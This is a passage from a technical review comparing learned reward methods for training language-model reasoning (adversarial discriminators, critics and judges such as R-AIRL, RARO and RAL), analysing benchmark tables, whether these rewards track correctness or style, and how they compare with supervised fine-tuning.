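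The step reward is also useful at test time, when the system samples many solutions, scores each by its worst step, and adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. This weighted vote raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.3% and beat a plain majority vote. The reward also improved the answers of models it hadn't trained with. On a weak Mistral-based model, it raised MATH500 accuracy from 28.6% to 46.6%, compared with 44.2% for the best reward model trained on labelled steps.

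### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: judging slices of a trace

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator is meant to judge whether the reasoning is sound. The method cuts each trace into slices of at most about 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a brief analysis, then "yes" or "no", then an explanation. The policy's reward is the share of slices marked "yes", plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

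The discriminator's knowledge of soundness comes partly from another model. Before the adversarial stage, it trains on slices that o4-mini has labelled sound or unsound. During the adversarial stage it earns two rewards:

- One for telling reference slices from the policy's slices, as in an ordinary adversarial method.
- One, with half the weight, for agreeing with the verifier, so that its verdicts on a trace match whether the final answer was right.

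These two rewards can conflict. If the policy solves the odd-numbers question with the n² rule, the first rewards the discriminator for rejecting the slice, because the policy wrote it, and the second rewards the discriminator for accepting it, because the answer is correct.

In a published example of slice-level judgement, the discriminator correctly rejected a slice claiming that every multiple of 4 is the difference of two positive squares, since 4 itself is not. But it wrongly explained that the exceptions are numbers equal to 4 times the square of a prime. One such number is 16 = 4 × 2², which equals 25 − 9. The discriminator also accepted the slice's claim that every odd number is the difference of two positive squares, although 1 is not.

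The main experiments started from models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator, on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Training signal | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Verifier only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
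| Verifier and an off-the-shelf critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Verifier and a frozen discriminator trained on o4-mini's labels | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Verifier and a co-trained discriminator | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The verifier alone accounted for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024 and 2.7 of the 6.3 gained on AIME 2025. The off-the-shelf critic added almost nothing. Training on o4-mini's labels added 2.3 points over the verifier on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AIME 2025. This training is distillation of o4-mini's judgement, not adversarial learning.

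Co-training added the rest of the gain, but it also uses the verifier through the agreement reward. The agreement reward alone gave scores of 59.4 and 42.8, so telling references from policy output accounts for 1.9 and 1.5 points. Each score averages 30 samples per problem, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 1.9 points is about half a problem.

The discriminator can also work without the verifier's reward. Liu and colleagues stopped each trace after three slices and trained the policy only on the discriminator's output. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.7% after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the verifier's reward alone. A policy trained this way never has to finish a solution during training, so the method suits proofs and other work whose results are hard to check. The discriminator would still need labelled slices from a model that can judge such work.

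In a separate demonstration, the discriminator learned to tell reasoning traces by Google's Gemini from traces by DeepSeek's model, and the policy trained against it. Human experts distinguished the policy's traces from those of Gemini 82.3% of the time before training and 55.9% afterwards. The policy never trained directly on Gemini traces, so it learned the style only through the reward.

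## When a problem has several correct solutions

If a discriminator is trained to distinguish Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, it rewards the policy for writing like Gemini, even when the reasoning is wrong. When a problem has one correct answer and the expert is reliable, the solutions that resemble the expert's are mostly the correct ones. But many problems have several correct solutions, and an expert usually prefers some of them. Rewarding resemblance to the expert can then make the policy less likely to produce the others.

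### A correct method with a negative advantage

Suppose methods A and B both solve a problem. The expert uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. The policy uses A 20% of the time, B 60%, and a third method, which gives a wrong answer, the remaining 20%. If the discriminator can distinguish the methods, its ideal score for each one is the expert's share divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's shares.

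| Solution | Expert | Policy | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | +0.57 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Wrong method | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |

The policy's mean reward is 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.25. Method B's reward of 0.14 is below that, so training makes B less likely even though it always gives the right answer. A verifier would give A and B each a reward of 1, and B's advantage would be +0.20.

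The penalty doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If one update multiplies each probability by the exponential of its score and rescales, the policy uses A 34% of the time, B 51% and the wrong method 15%. B becomes less common relative to A, but the share of correct solutions rises from 80% to 85%. B also still ranks above the wrong method. Before the update, a group of eight samples contains no A solutions about 17% of the time, and in those groups training usually favours B.

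The penalty also shrinks as the policy changes. Once the policy uses A 90% of the time and B 10%, both methods score 0.5. If B fell below 10%, its score would rise above 0.5 and the policy would use it more often again.

This correction works only if the expert sometimes uses B. If a question has only one demonstration and it uses A, an ideal discriminator gives B a score of zero, the same as the wrong method. A real discriminator may do better if it has learned from other questions that the expert sometimes uses B.

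Multiplying the score by a verifier's result, as VARL does, doesn't help B. VARL's discriminator trains only on correct policy outputs, of which 25% use A and 75% use B. Its ideal score for B is 0.12, and B's advantage is still −0.11.

### How other designs score the two methods

The next table compares several reward designs using the same shares and assuming ideal discriminators and critics. Advantages are shown before any division by the standard deviation.

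| Design | A | B | Wrong | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator that can see the method | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Answer-matching policy traces count as positives | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Pairwise critic that looks for the expert | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Pairwise critic that checks correctness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Judge that receives identical final answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | +0.11 |

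R-AIRL labels each trace by whether its answer matches the expert's. A classifier that reads the whole trace can then score correct solutions A and B equally, but only because the expert's answer serves as a correctness label. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that this label can miss hidden errors and penalise partially correct traces. If the expert's answer is wrong, every correct solution becomes a negative example. Matching also fails on puzzles such as Countdown, where two different expressions can both be right.

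R-AIRL's corrupted expert traces also affect the rewards for early tokens. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of expert traces, corrupted copies and policy traces, and the injected errors come late. The ratio of positive to negative examples is then 1.1 to 0.9 for openings that use A, because the corrupted copies mostly use A as well, and 0.7 to 0.1 for openings that use B. The ideal log-odds are 0.20 for A and 1.95 for B, so the interval and dense rewards would favour B at this stage, the opposite of the usual bias.

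In RARO, the critic receives only answers, so the method matters only when the answer reveals it, as a Countdown expression does. If the critic checks both expressions and finds them correct, it can declare a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. But the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer. When it compares an A answer with a B answer, the chance that the expert wrote the A answer is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or 96%. Choosing A gives the critic an average reward of 0.96, compared with 0.55 for a tie. A critic that fully optimised its reward would therefore reject the policy's B answers unless the expert had also used B.

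The critic's prompt has the opposite effect, because it asks which answer is correct. Raising the critic's tie reward would also help B, since the critic would need more confidence to name the expert. Cai and colleagues tried tie rewards of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 on DeepMath and got validation accuracies of 41.1%, 42.0% and 40.7%. These differences are small, but DeepMath problems have well-defined answers, so the test gives little evidence about problems with several correct solutions.

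RAL's judge also receives only the answer. If A and B both lead to 100, the judge can't distinguish them, and the policy can use either. But the judge can still penalise a correct answer written in an unusual form. In the SMILES task, the verifier counts atoms, so it accepts both C2H4O2 and C2O2H4, as does the format check. If the references always list hydrogen before oxygen, the judge can learn to give the second version a low score. This does little harm when the policy can copy the convention, but more when the form of the answer depends on the method used to reach it.

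### Rewards for matching the expert's steps

Rewards for individual steps leave less room for alternative methods. The alignment procedure in *GRACE* takes its wrong steps only from solutions with a wrong final answer, so a fully correct B solution never supplies one. But if a B solution contains a slip, the procedure can label one of its valid steps as wrong. Suppose the reference for the odd-numbers question has the steps 10 / 2 = 5, 1 + 19 = 20 and 5 × 20 = 100. The model counts the odd numbers correctly, (1 + 19) / 2 = 10, and then writes 10² = 110. The result of its first step, 10, doesn't match the result of any reference step, so the procedure labels that step as wrong and stops, and the actual mistake never becomes a training example.

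Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward each step for its textual similarity to the expert's. They split an expert solution into steps and build a separate training prompt for each step except the last. The prompt contains the question and the expert's previous steps. The policy writes private reasoning and then its own version of the next step. The reward is

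R = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching elements in the two steps and T is their combined length. The reward is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for no overlap, and a badly formatted output gets −1. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards. Because the private reasoning isn't scored, the policy can think in its own way as long as the resulting step resembles the expert's.

This reward can rank a wrong step above a correct one. If it compares characters and the expert's first step is "10 / 2 = 5", the scores are:

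| Policy's first step | Correct | Matching characters | Combined length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2 = 4 | no | 9 | 20 | 0.90 |
| (1 + 19) / 2 = 10 | yes | 8 | 27 | 0.59 |

Two features of the method reduce this problem in practice. After the first step, the prompt contains the expert's earlier steps, so the policy has less reason to choose a different method. Deng and colleagues also found that adding the title of the next step to the prompt improved results. A title such as "Coprime Pairs" indicates which approach the expert took. The policy therefore mostly learns to carry out the expert's plan and gets little practice in choosing one.

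Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek's R1. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven scores from four sets of competition-level problems.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Step similarity, then right-or-wrong reward | 28.3 |

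The evidence for step similarity is weaker than the table suggests. Its seven published scores average 26.9%, not the reported 27.6%, so either the average or one of the scores is probably a misprint. At 26.9%, it leads whole-solution similarity by only 1.0 point. The method also needed a filter that removes questions whose sampled steps all get nearly the same reward. Without the filter it averaged 24.7%, almost the same as the starting model.

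The method also worked in programming, where different commands often do the same job. The expert data were 5,000 sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed software problems, split into 134,000 steps, and the reward compared the policy's command with Claude's. The share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved rose from 5.8% to 14.8% when it was given the files to edit, and from 3.2% to 8.6% when it had to find them. Penalising commands equivalent to Claude's evidently didn't prevent a large gain, though the starting point was low. Deng and colleagues say that the method needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps. They don't list the penalty on correct steps that the expert didn't take as a limitation, but they plan to compare other similarity functions.

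### Evidence from Countdown

Countdown is a useful test because many puzzles have more than one correct expression. On the version RAL used, the judge's accuracy stayed above chance throughout training. Bou and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the policy's solutions can be correct and still differ from the references.

In the two-method example, suppose the policy no longer makes mistakes and uses A 25% of the time and B 75%. An ideal judge labels every A solution as the expert's and every B solution as the policy's. It is right on 90% of expert solutions and 75% of the policy's, or 82.5% overall. On a task with one correct answer, its accuracy would have dropped to 50%. Judge accuracy is therefore a poor measure of progress when several answers are correct. It could also be a poor signal for RAL's training procedure, which skips most judge updates when accuracy is above 75%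 on this task.

The policy still improved. Its expressions came steadily closer to the target number, while those of the verifier-trained policies stayed further away. Larger judges' scores tracked this distance more closely. This suggests that the judge penalised wrong expressions more than unfamiliar correct ones, as in the example. The rules in the judge's prompt probably helped.

Other results on Countdown are consistent with this. RARO and the textual-similarity reward of Hernandez and colleagues both raised accuracy far above the starting model's, although each compared the policy's answer with a single reference expression.

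These accuracy gains don't show whether the policy still uses a variety of methods, because a policy that learned one reliable way to build expressions could score the same as one that used five. Counting the distinct correct expressions a policy finds for each puzzle, before and after training, would measure this directly.

Bou and colleagues measured how much the subject and wording of their biomedical abstracts varied across answers to one open-ended prompt. A policy could keep that kind of variety and still solve every mathematics problem in the expert's preferred way.

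### When matching the expert is the goal

One could reply that the reward in the two-method example works as intended. RARO is derived from the goal of making the expert's answers as likely as possible. By that standard, a policy that uses B 60% of the time when the expert uses it 10% of the time uses B too often, and a lower reward for B corrects this.

The expert's preference may also be informative, since method A may be easier to check or work on more problems. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, both a small edit and a full rewrite could pass the tests, but programmers had good reason to prefer the small edit. Matching can also preserve variety if the demonstrations are varied. In the story-writing experiment, the policy trained without demonstrations favoured an ominous tone far more than people did, so matching the human mix would have made it more diverse.

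Matching the expert conflicts with solving the problem when the policy is better at a method the expert rarely uses. Suppose the policy succeeds in 50% of its attempts with method A and 90% with method B, and it tries A 20% of the time and B otherwise, for an accuracy of 82%. The expert is always correct and uses A 90% of the time. An ideal discriminator gives wrong solutions 0, correct A solutions 0.90 and correct B solutions 0.12. An attempt with A therefore earns 0.45 on average and an attempt with B earns 0.11, so the policy is rewarded more for A even though it is more accurate with B.

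The policy shifts towards A until A and B give the same average reward, which happens when it uses A in about four attempts out of five and its accuracy has fallen to 57%. A verifier's reward would have led it to use B every time and reach 90%. Adding a verifier to the discriminator's reward would not prevent the fall, because wrong solutions already get zero reward. Practice might prevent it, because a policy that became as good at A as at B could match the expert without losing accuracy.

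Without a verifier, it is harder to tell whether a reward wrongly penalizes unfamiliar solutions. RARO's rewards oscillated during poetry training, and Cai and colleagues say it will be important to learn when such oscillation reflects several equally valid styles and when it is harmful instability. The dataset has one human poem per prompt, so every other good poem differs from the reference.

The conflict is greatest when the policy finds a correct method that the expert never uses. An ideal discriminator that can detect the method gives it a score of zero, however short or general it is, while a verifier gives it full reward the first time the policy samples it.

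## Do the learned rewards track correctness, reasoning quality or style?

A discriminator can penalise an unfamiliar correct method only if it detects the method. Researchers have tested what real discriminators detect by comparing the scores they give correct and wrong traces, changing their training labels, measuring how far wrong answers are from the correct ones, and planting mistakes to see whether they find them. Each test only partly separates correctness, reasoning quality and style.

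### Scores of correct and wrong traces

The simplest test compares the rewards of the policy's own traces that reach right answers with those that reach wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B with the interval reward on MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues found a higher average reward for correct traces, with a t-statistic of 87.43. A t-statistic divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, so it grows with the number of traces. This value rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how reliably the reward ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one.

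AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, directly measures whether a reward tracks correctness. It is the probability that a random correct trace scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. If three correct traces score 2.0, 0.5 and −0.2 and two wrong ones score 0.8 and −1.0, the correct trace scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 67%. Across R-AIRL's 27 combinations of policy, dataset and granularity, AUROC ranged from 60.2% to 86.8%, with a median of 74.8%. The wrong traces are the policy's natural mistakes, so this is a fair test of correctness.

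However, if the AUROC calculation pools traces from many questions, a reward can also do well by recognising easy questions. Suppose the policy solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the reward gives every trace on the easy question the same high score and every trace on the hard question the same low score. AUROC would be 90%, although the reward couldn't choose between two traces for the same question. This can't be the whole explanation for R-AIRL, because its reward also improves reranking, which compares traces for a single question.

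AUROC is also a poor measure of how much a reward depends on style when one model wrote all the traces. In the earlier illustration, 80% of the expert's solutions and 10% of the policy's open with "We pair", and the ideal discriminator scores a wrong solution with that opening above a correct one without it. On the policy's own traces, its AUROC would still be 91%. The 10% of correct traces with the opening outscore every wrong trace, and the other 90% outscore only the 90% of wrong traces that also lack it, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9. Most of the policy's traces share a style, so correctness decides most pairs even when the reward gives style more weight.

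### Changing the discriminator's labels

An ablation on GSM8K comes closer to separating correctness from style. Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the interval reward and varied the discriminator's labels. Runs without answer agreement drop the rule that counts policy traces as positive when their final answer matches the expert's. The last three rows add corrupted expert traces. Calibration error is the average gap between the discriminator's probabilities and the true share of correct traces.

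| Discriminator's training labels | Pass@1 (%) | Gain from reranking | AUROC (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31 | +4 | 62 | 8 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | +8 | 77 | 22 |
| + shifted numbers | 58 | +10 | 78 | 34 |
| + swapped numbers | 56 | +15 | 84 | 27 |
| + flipped operators | 56 | +18 | 85 | 31 |

Answer agreement accounts for nearly all the improvement in the trained policy. Corrupted traces left pass@1 within its confidence interval of about two points, but they made the discriminator better at ranking and more than doubled the reranking gain. The discriminator's worse calibration matters less for training than it might seem, because GRPO ignores a shift common to the whole group. Corrupted traces probably cause such a shift by adding negative examples that the policy never writes, which lowers all the discriminator's probabilities together.

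The same experiment measured how strongly the reward correlated with correctness and with format. Without answer agreement, the correlation was 0.18 with correctness and 0.28 with format, so the reward tracked format more closely. With answer agreement, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.47. With all the corruptions, it reached 0.54, and the correlation with format fell to 0.11. Squaring the first and last correlations shows that the share of the variation in reward that correctness accounts for on its own rose from 3% to 29%, while the share for format fell from 8% to 1%.

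Fanconi and colleagues conclude that answer agreement is key to rewards that track reasoning quality instead of superficial style. Their results support a narrower claim, because they measured whether the final answer was right, not whether the steps were sound. Format is also only one kind of style. *DynaCF* (2026), which tries to reduce shortcut learning in reward models, lists response length, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as well. The correlations with correctness and format may also overlap, because a trace with a malformed answer is likely to count as wrong. Comparing correct traces with good and bad formatting would separate the two.

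The ablation covers one policy on one dataset, and other runs suggest that AUROC may be an unreliable guide for choosing a training setup. In six runs with Llama-3.2-3B that differed only in how they clipped the reward, the run with the highest AUROC (89%) had a pass@1 of 54%, while the run with the lowest (83%) had 58%. Six runs can't establish a trend, but one possible explanation is that a weaker policy makes more obvious mistakes, which are easier to rank.

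### Judge scores and the size of the error

RAL labels answers only by source, the kind of labelling that produced the format-following reward in R-AIRL's ablation. Its results were much better. On the three tasks with a hidden verifier, Bou and colleagues compared the judge's score with the size of the error in each answer:

- For multiplication, the error is the distance from the true product divided by the product, capped at 1.
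- For Countdown-Code, it is the distance between the expression's value and the target, divided by the target and capped at 1.
- For SMILES-to-formula, it is the number of atoms by which the formula is wrong, added up over the elements. The four wrong formulas for acetic acid in the earlier example, from C2H3O2 to C2H8O, miss by 1, 2, 3 and 5 atoms.

The judge's scores fell as the error grew. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, this correlation was stronger for larger judges, and on multiplication the difference was clearest late in training. Larger judges also improved the policy faster, and Bou and colleagues suggest this is because their rewards follow the hidden objective more closely. On multiplication, lower scores still went with larger errors even as the judge's accuracy at telling references from policy answers approached chance (50%).

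These answers are numbers, expressions and formulas, so the test mostly measures correctness. It is weaker evidence of whether the judge grades wrong answers by how close they are. Suppose four answers are correct and four have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A judge that gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would still have a correlation of −0.85 with the error. Repeating the calculation on only the wrong answers would test whether the judge gives closer answers higher scores.

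A judge's scores can also correlate with the error measures when the judge makes only crude checks. In the earlier example, where the product is 24,534,638, the wrong answer 24,531,638 has a relative error of about 0.0001, while 2,453,463, which lacks the last digit, has an error of 0.9. A judge that only counted digits would show a clear correlation. On Countdown-Code, an expression that reaches the target but uses a number twice has an error of zero, and Bou and colleagues warn that numerical closeness doesn't make a solution valid. RAL's final accuracy is better evidence that the judge recognises exact answers, since rewards based only on digit count could not have trained a policy to solve 94.9% of the multiplication questions.

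RAL's judge receives a short answer with little room for style, while the discriminator in the weakest R-AIRL variant receives the full trace, where layout and wording can separate the sources. RAL's judges were also much larger than the policy in some runs, so text length may not be the only reason the results differ. The grant abstracts are long and style matters most there, but they have no hidden error to measure.

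### Locating a planted mistake

A reasoning trace can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer. Fanconi and colleagues built such traces from correct GSM8K solutions generated by Qwen2.5-7B after SFT. They swapped one operator or changed one number in the reasoning but kept the final answer, so a verifier that checks the answer would pass every trace. They then found the largest one-step drop in the reward and counted a hit if it lay within a set distance of the inserted mistake, either one or seven tokens. Each cell below gives the hit rate in per cent, followed by the rate expected by chance.

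| Reward trained with | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 / 11.4 | 54.9 / 31.3 | 65.5 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 / 12.1 | 80.6 / 33.1 | 86.1 / 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 / 11.7 | 70.3 / 31.8 | 78.9 / 52.9 |

The interval reward has the highest figure, 86.1%, but it scores text in blocks of 15 tokens, so guessing succeeds 56.0% of the time. The dense reward's 65.8% within one token is more impressive because guessing succeeds only 12.1% of the time. Dense rewards trained the worst policies in several settings, but they can still be useful for diagnosis.

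The test uses the same kinds of mistake as R-AIRL's corrupted training traces, which makes it less demanding than it looks. Some of those traces may keep a correct final answer. If so, they are the only training examples in which unsound steps that reach a right answer are labelled negative. The result therefore shows that the discriminator recognises a familiar kind of edit in new solutions.

A simpler method might do as well. Any competent language model would give 103 a low probability after "5 × 20 =", so the sharpest drop in token probability would often mark the same place. Dense-Path REINFORCE's reward, computed only from two models' likelihoods, also fell sharply at a changed digit. Fanconi and colleagues compare their results only with chance, so their test doesn't show how much the adversarial training contributed.

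Natural mistakes are often harder to notice than planted ones. A model adding the odd numbers from 1 to 19 might count nine of them instead of ten, multiply by their average of 10, and get 90. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that models that score individual reasoning steps often give high scores to plausible but wrong ones. It attributes part of this to the training data, where even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first decisive error, which skews the labels towards "correct". R-AIRL's labels skew the other way, because every token of a trace with a mismatched answer counts as negative. Its discriminator may therefore have a different bias, but there is no reason to assume that it finds plausible errors as easily as planted ones.

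One published example from a natural trace is encouraging. The reward stays positive through the valid steps and falls at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic in that step is correct, so the mistake must lie in what it calculates, which an arithmetic check would miss. Measuring how often the reward falls at the first mistake would require many natural solutions with that mistake marked, such as those Lai and colleagues collected for Step-DPO. The model-written corruptions for MMLU-Pro and MedReason are more natural than changed digits, but they lead to wrong answers, so they can't show whether the reward tracks sound reasoning separately from correct answers.

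The format of the trace could also affect the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examined experiments that corrupt one step in a chain of thought to see how much the step matters. It found that sensitivity to the middle steps changed with the chain's format, and warns that a step's score may reflect its consistency with the stated answer instead of its contribution to reaching it. R-AIRL's dense reward is partly protected from this problem because it scores each token using only the text so far. The sparse reward, which trained the best policies in most settings, comes at the last token, after the answer, and could in principle ignore the reasoning. Testing chains with and without an explicit final answer, as *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends, would show how far the sparse reward depends on the reasoning.

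### Known answers in the labels and the checkpoints

In R-AIRL's ablation, pass@1 was 25 points lower without final-answer matching. Fanconi and colleagues call the labels from this matching intentionally weak supervision and point out that they need no step labels or preference data. That is a fair defence on annotation effort, since the answer comes with the demonstration. But the match could also be used directly as a right-or-wrong reward, and a right-or-wrong reward trained the better policy in all nine settings. The learned reward's remaining advantage is that it can rank samples on new questions.

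Correctness also affected the choice of checkpoint. Fanconi and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both chose checkpoints by validation performance, which Cai and colleagues measured for poetry with GPT-5's scores. Bou and colleagues regularly tested RAL on the held-out questions during training and reported its best accuracy.

Reporting the best of several tests on the same questions slightly inflates the result. The multiplication policy was tested every 250 steps for 3,000 steps. If its true accuracy had levelled off at 86% and the 12 tests were independent, the best result would be about two points too high on average. All three papers apply the same rule to their baselines, so the comparisons are roughly fair. But the rule favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, as it tends to in adversarial training.

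The larger problem is that a user without a verifier could not choose the final model this way. Fanconi and colleagues describe their accuracy curves as diagnostic only, but they use them to select the final model, though not to update the policy. The signals available during training are poor substitutes for accuracy. In some R-AIRL runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy did not, and a judge's accuracy can stay high because the policy solves problems differently from the expert. Reporting the last checkpoint next to the best one would show how much the selection mattered. Bou and colleagues come closest to this on the grant abstracts, where they report the fooling rate at the final checkpoint, though outside judges measured it.

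### Reasoning the judge never receives

RARO's critic and RAL's judge never receive the policy's reasoning, so accuracy on these tasks is evidence of improved reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning produces better answers.

Verifier rewards have the same gap. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on outcomes doesn't ensure that a reader can check the reasoning, or that the answer depends on it. Bou and colleagues read some of RAL's traces on multiplication and found them comparable to those of the policy trained with a verifier. This is weak evidence that RAL's reasoning is as good as RLVR's, because they read only a sample by hand and multiplication leaves little room for different kinds of argument.

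RARO's critic writes out its reasons before choosing an answer, but its reward depends only on the choice. *RightDiff* (2026) compared a judge trained this way with one that was also rewarded for basing its verdict on the right differences between the answers. Over 200 training steps, the two earned about the same outcome reward, but the first judge's explanations drifted steadily away from the reference evidence. It more often reached the right verdict without the right evidence, and its shortcuts held up on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones. RARO's policy never receives the critic's explanations, so poor ones do no direct harm. They would matter if the critic's verdicts became unreliable on answers harder than those it trained on. Such drift may also help explain why Cai and colleagues couldn't extract a stable rubric from the critic's justifications.

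### Changing the style and keeping the content

The most direct test would be to rewrite a solution in another style without changing its content, then measure how much its score changes. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on process reward models. It applies transformations that change the structure of the reasoning but preserve the final answer, and evaluates five models on 4,687 chains from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench, a benchmark for step-level scoring. It measures reward inflation separately from the loss of sensitivity to correctness, since a model can raise all its scores without ranking solutions any worse.

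Of the models tested, Math-Shepherd, a process reward model for mathematics, was the most sensitive to changes in position. Its correlation with correctness fell by 0.152, and its score inflation rate was 32.8%. Changes to how confident the text sounded also distorted the models' estimates of correctness. The test did not include the rewards from R-AIRL, RARO or RAL, but it shows that a reward model trained to judge reasoning can respond to presentation.

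*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared rewrites of a small model's mathematical solutions. GPT-5.2 used a five-point scale to rate how well each rewrite preserved the original's equations, definitions and trial-and-error steps, ignoring format. The table gives these ratings and the scores from a reward model.

| Rewrite | Content preserved (out of 5) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| In a style matched to the small model | 4.77 | 1.37 |
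| By a stronger model | 3.91 | 1.88 |

The reward model gave a higher score to the version that differed more from the original. This suggests that it rewards polish, although the stronger model also repaired and reorganised the solutions, so some of the higher score may have been deserved. To test the effect of polish alone, the rewrites would need to keep the mistakes as well as the correct steps.

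No such test has turned up for R-AIRL, RARO or RAL. For R-AIRL, it would take correct and wrong traces, write each one in both the expert's and the policy's style, and score all four versions with the trained discriminator. The "We pair" illustration shows what the results could look like. These are the ideal log-odds from that example:

| | Expert's opening | Policy's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.54 | −1.04 |
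| Wrong answer | 0 | −3.58 |

Changing a wrong answer to a correct one adds 2.54 to the reward in either style, and replacing the policy's opening with the expert's adds 3.58 whether the answer is right or wrong. The AUROC on the policy's own traces was 91%, but this comparison would show that style affects the reward more than correctness does. If the reward tracked only correctness, the scores within each row would be equal. Adding a third row of traces with two errors that cancel out would also test whether the reward tracks sound reasoning.

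The same design would suit RAL's grant abstracts. An editor could rewrite a rejected proposal in the style of a funded one, and the reverse, without changing the hypotheses or planned experiments. If the judge's scores changed with the style, the judge would still be relying on surface cues despite the curriculum. Length would need its own control, since VARL's discriminator relied on it when given full stories. TraceForge's first, smaller critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps, and under RAL's curriculum style should lose influence as training goes on. Scoring the same rewrites at several checkpoints would test whether it does.

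## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Anyone who has expert demonstrations can use them for SFT, which needs no second model and no reinforcement learning. A learned reward has to beat SFT on the same data to justify its extra cost. The table collects the main published comparisons. Most scores are the percentage of problems solved with a single sampled answer, with three exceptions:

- For poetry, the score is the share of comparisons that the policy's poem won against a human one.
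- For Countdown-Code, it is the average reward.
- For grant abstracts, it is the share of comparisons in which model judges took the real abstract for the generated one.

R-AIRL's scores are for the sparse reward and RAL's for the best judge.

| Method | Task | Policy | SFT trained on | SFT | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Final answers | 40.7 | 54.4 |
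| RARO | DeepMath | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Final answers | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| RARO | DeepMath | Qwen2.5-3B | Final answers | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| RARO | DeepMath | Qwen2.5-7B | Final answers | 42.3 | 57.5 |
| RARO | Poetry | Qwen2.5-7B | Human poems | 5.9 | 25.0 |
| R-AIRL | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | Human traces | 70.1 | 85.8 |
| R-AIRL | GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Human traces | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| R-AIRL | GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | Human traces | 76.6 | 90.4 |
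| R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | Model-written traces | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | Model-written traces | 47.2 | 43.3 |
| R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | Model-written traces | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| R-AIRL | MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | Model-written traces | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| R-AIRL | MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | Model-written traces | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| R-AIRL | MedReason | Qwen3-4B | Model-written traces | 67.4 | 68.9 |
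| RAL | Multiplication | Qwen3-0.6B | Final answers | 0.5 | 94.9 |
| RAL | Countdown-Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Final answers | 44.9 | 87.8 |
| RAL | SMILES-to-formula | Qwen3-8B | Final answers | 94.5 | 81.6 |
| RAL | Grant abstracts | Qwen3-32B | Real abstracts | 4 | 35 |

The learned reward scored higher than SFT in 15 of the 18 rows, but the margin ranges from 94 points in its favour to 13 points in favour of SFT. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the SFT models were given.

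### SFT on final answers

RARO, RAL and their SFT baselines all learn from final answers. The SFT models learn to write the answer immediately, while RARO's and RAL's policies write a chain of thought first. On the tasks with a checkable answer, the compared models therefore differ both in training method and in whether they reason before answering.

RARO's lead over SFT on Countdown depends on how many tokens it has for reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that the SFT model scored 40.7% at every token limit from 256 to 4,096, presumably because its answers are much shorter than 256 tokens. RARO trailed it at 256 tokens, drew level at 512, and led by 13.7 points at the full limit of 2,048.

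On DeepMath, SFT was a weak baseline for the larger models. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% and the 7-billion-parameter model 44.2%, both slightly higher than after SFT. These models had already learned to work through a problem before answering, and training on bare answers probably discouraged this. RARO still gave a large improvement over the original 7-billion-parameter model, at 13.3 points compared with 15.2 over SFT.

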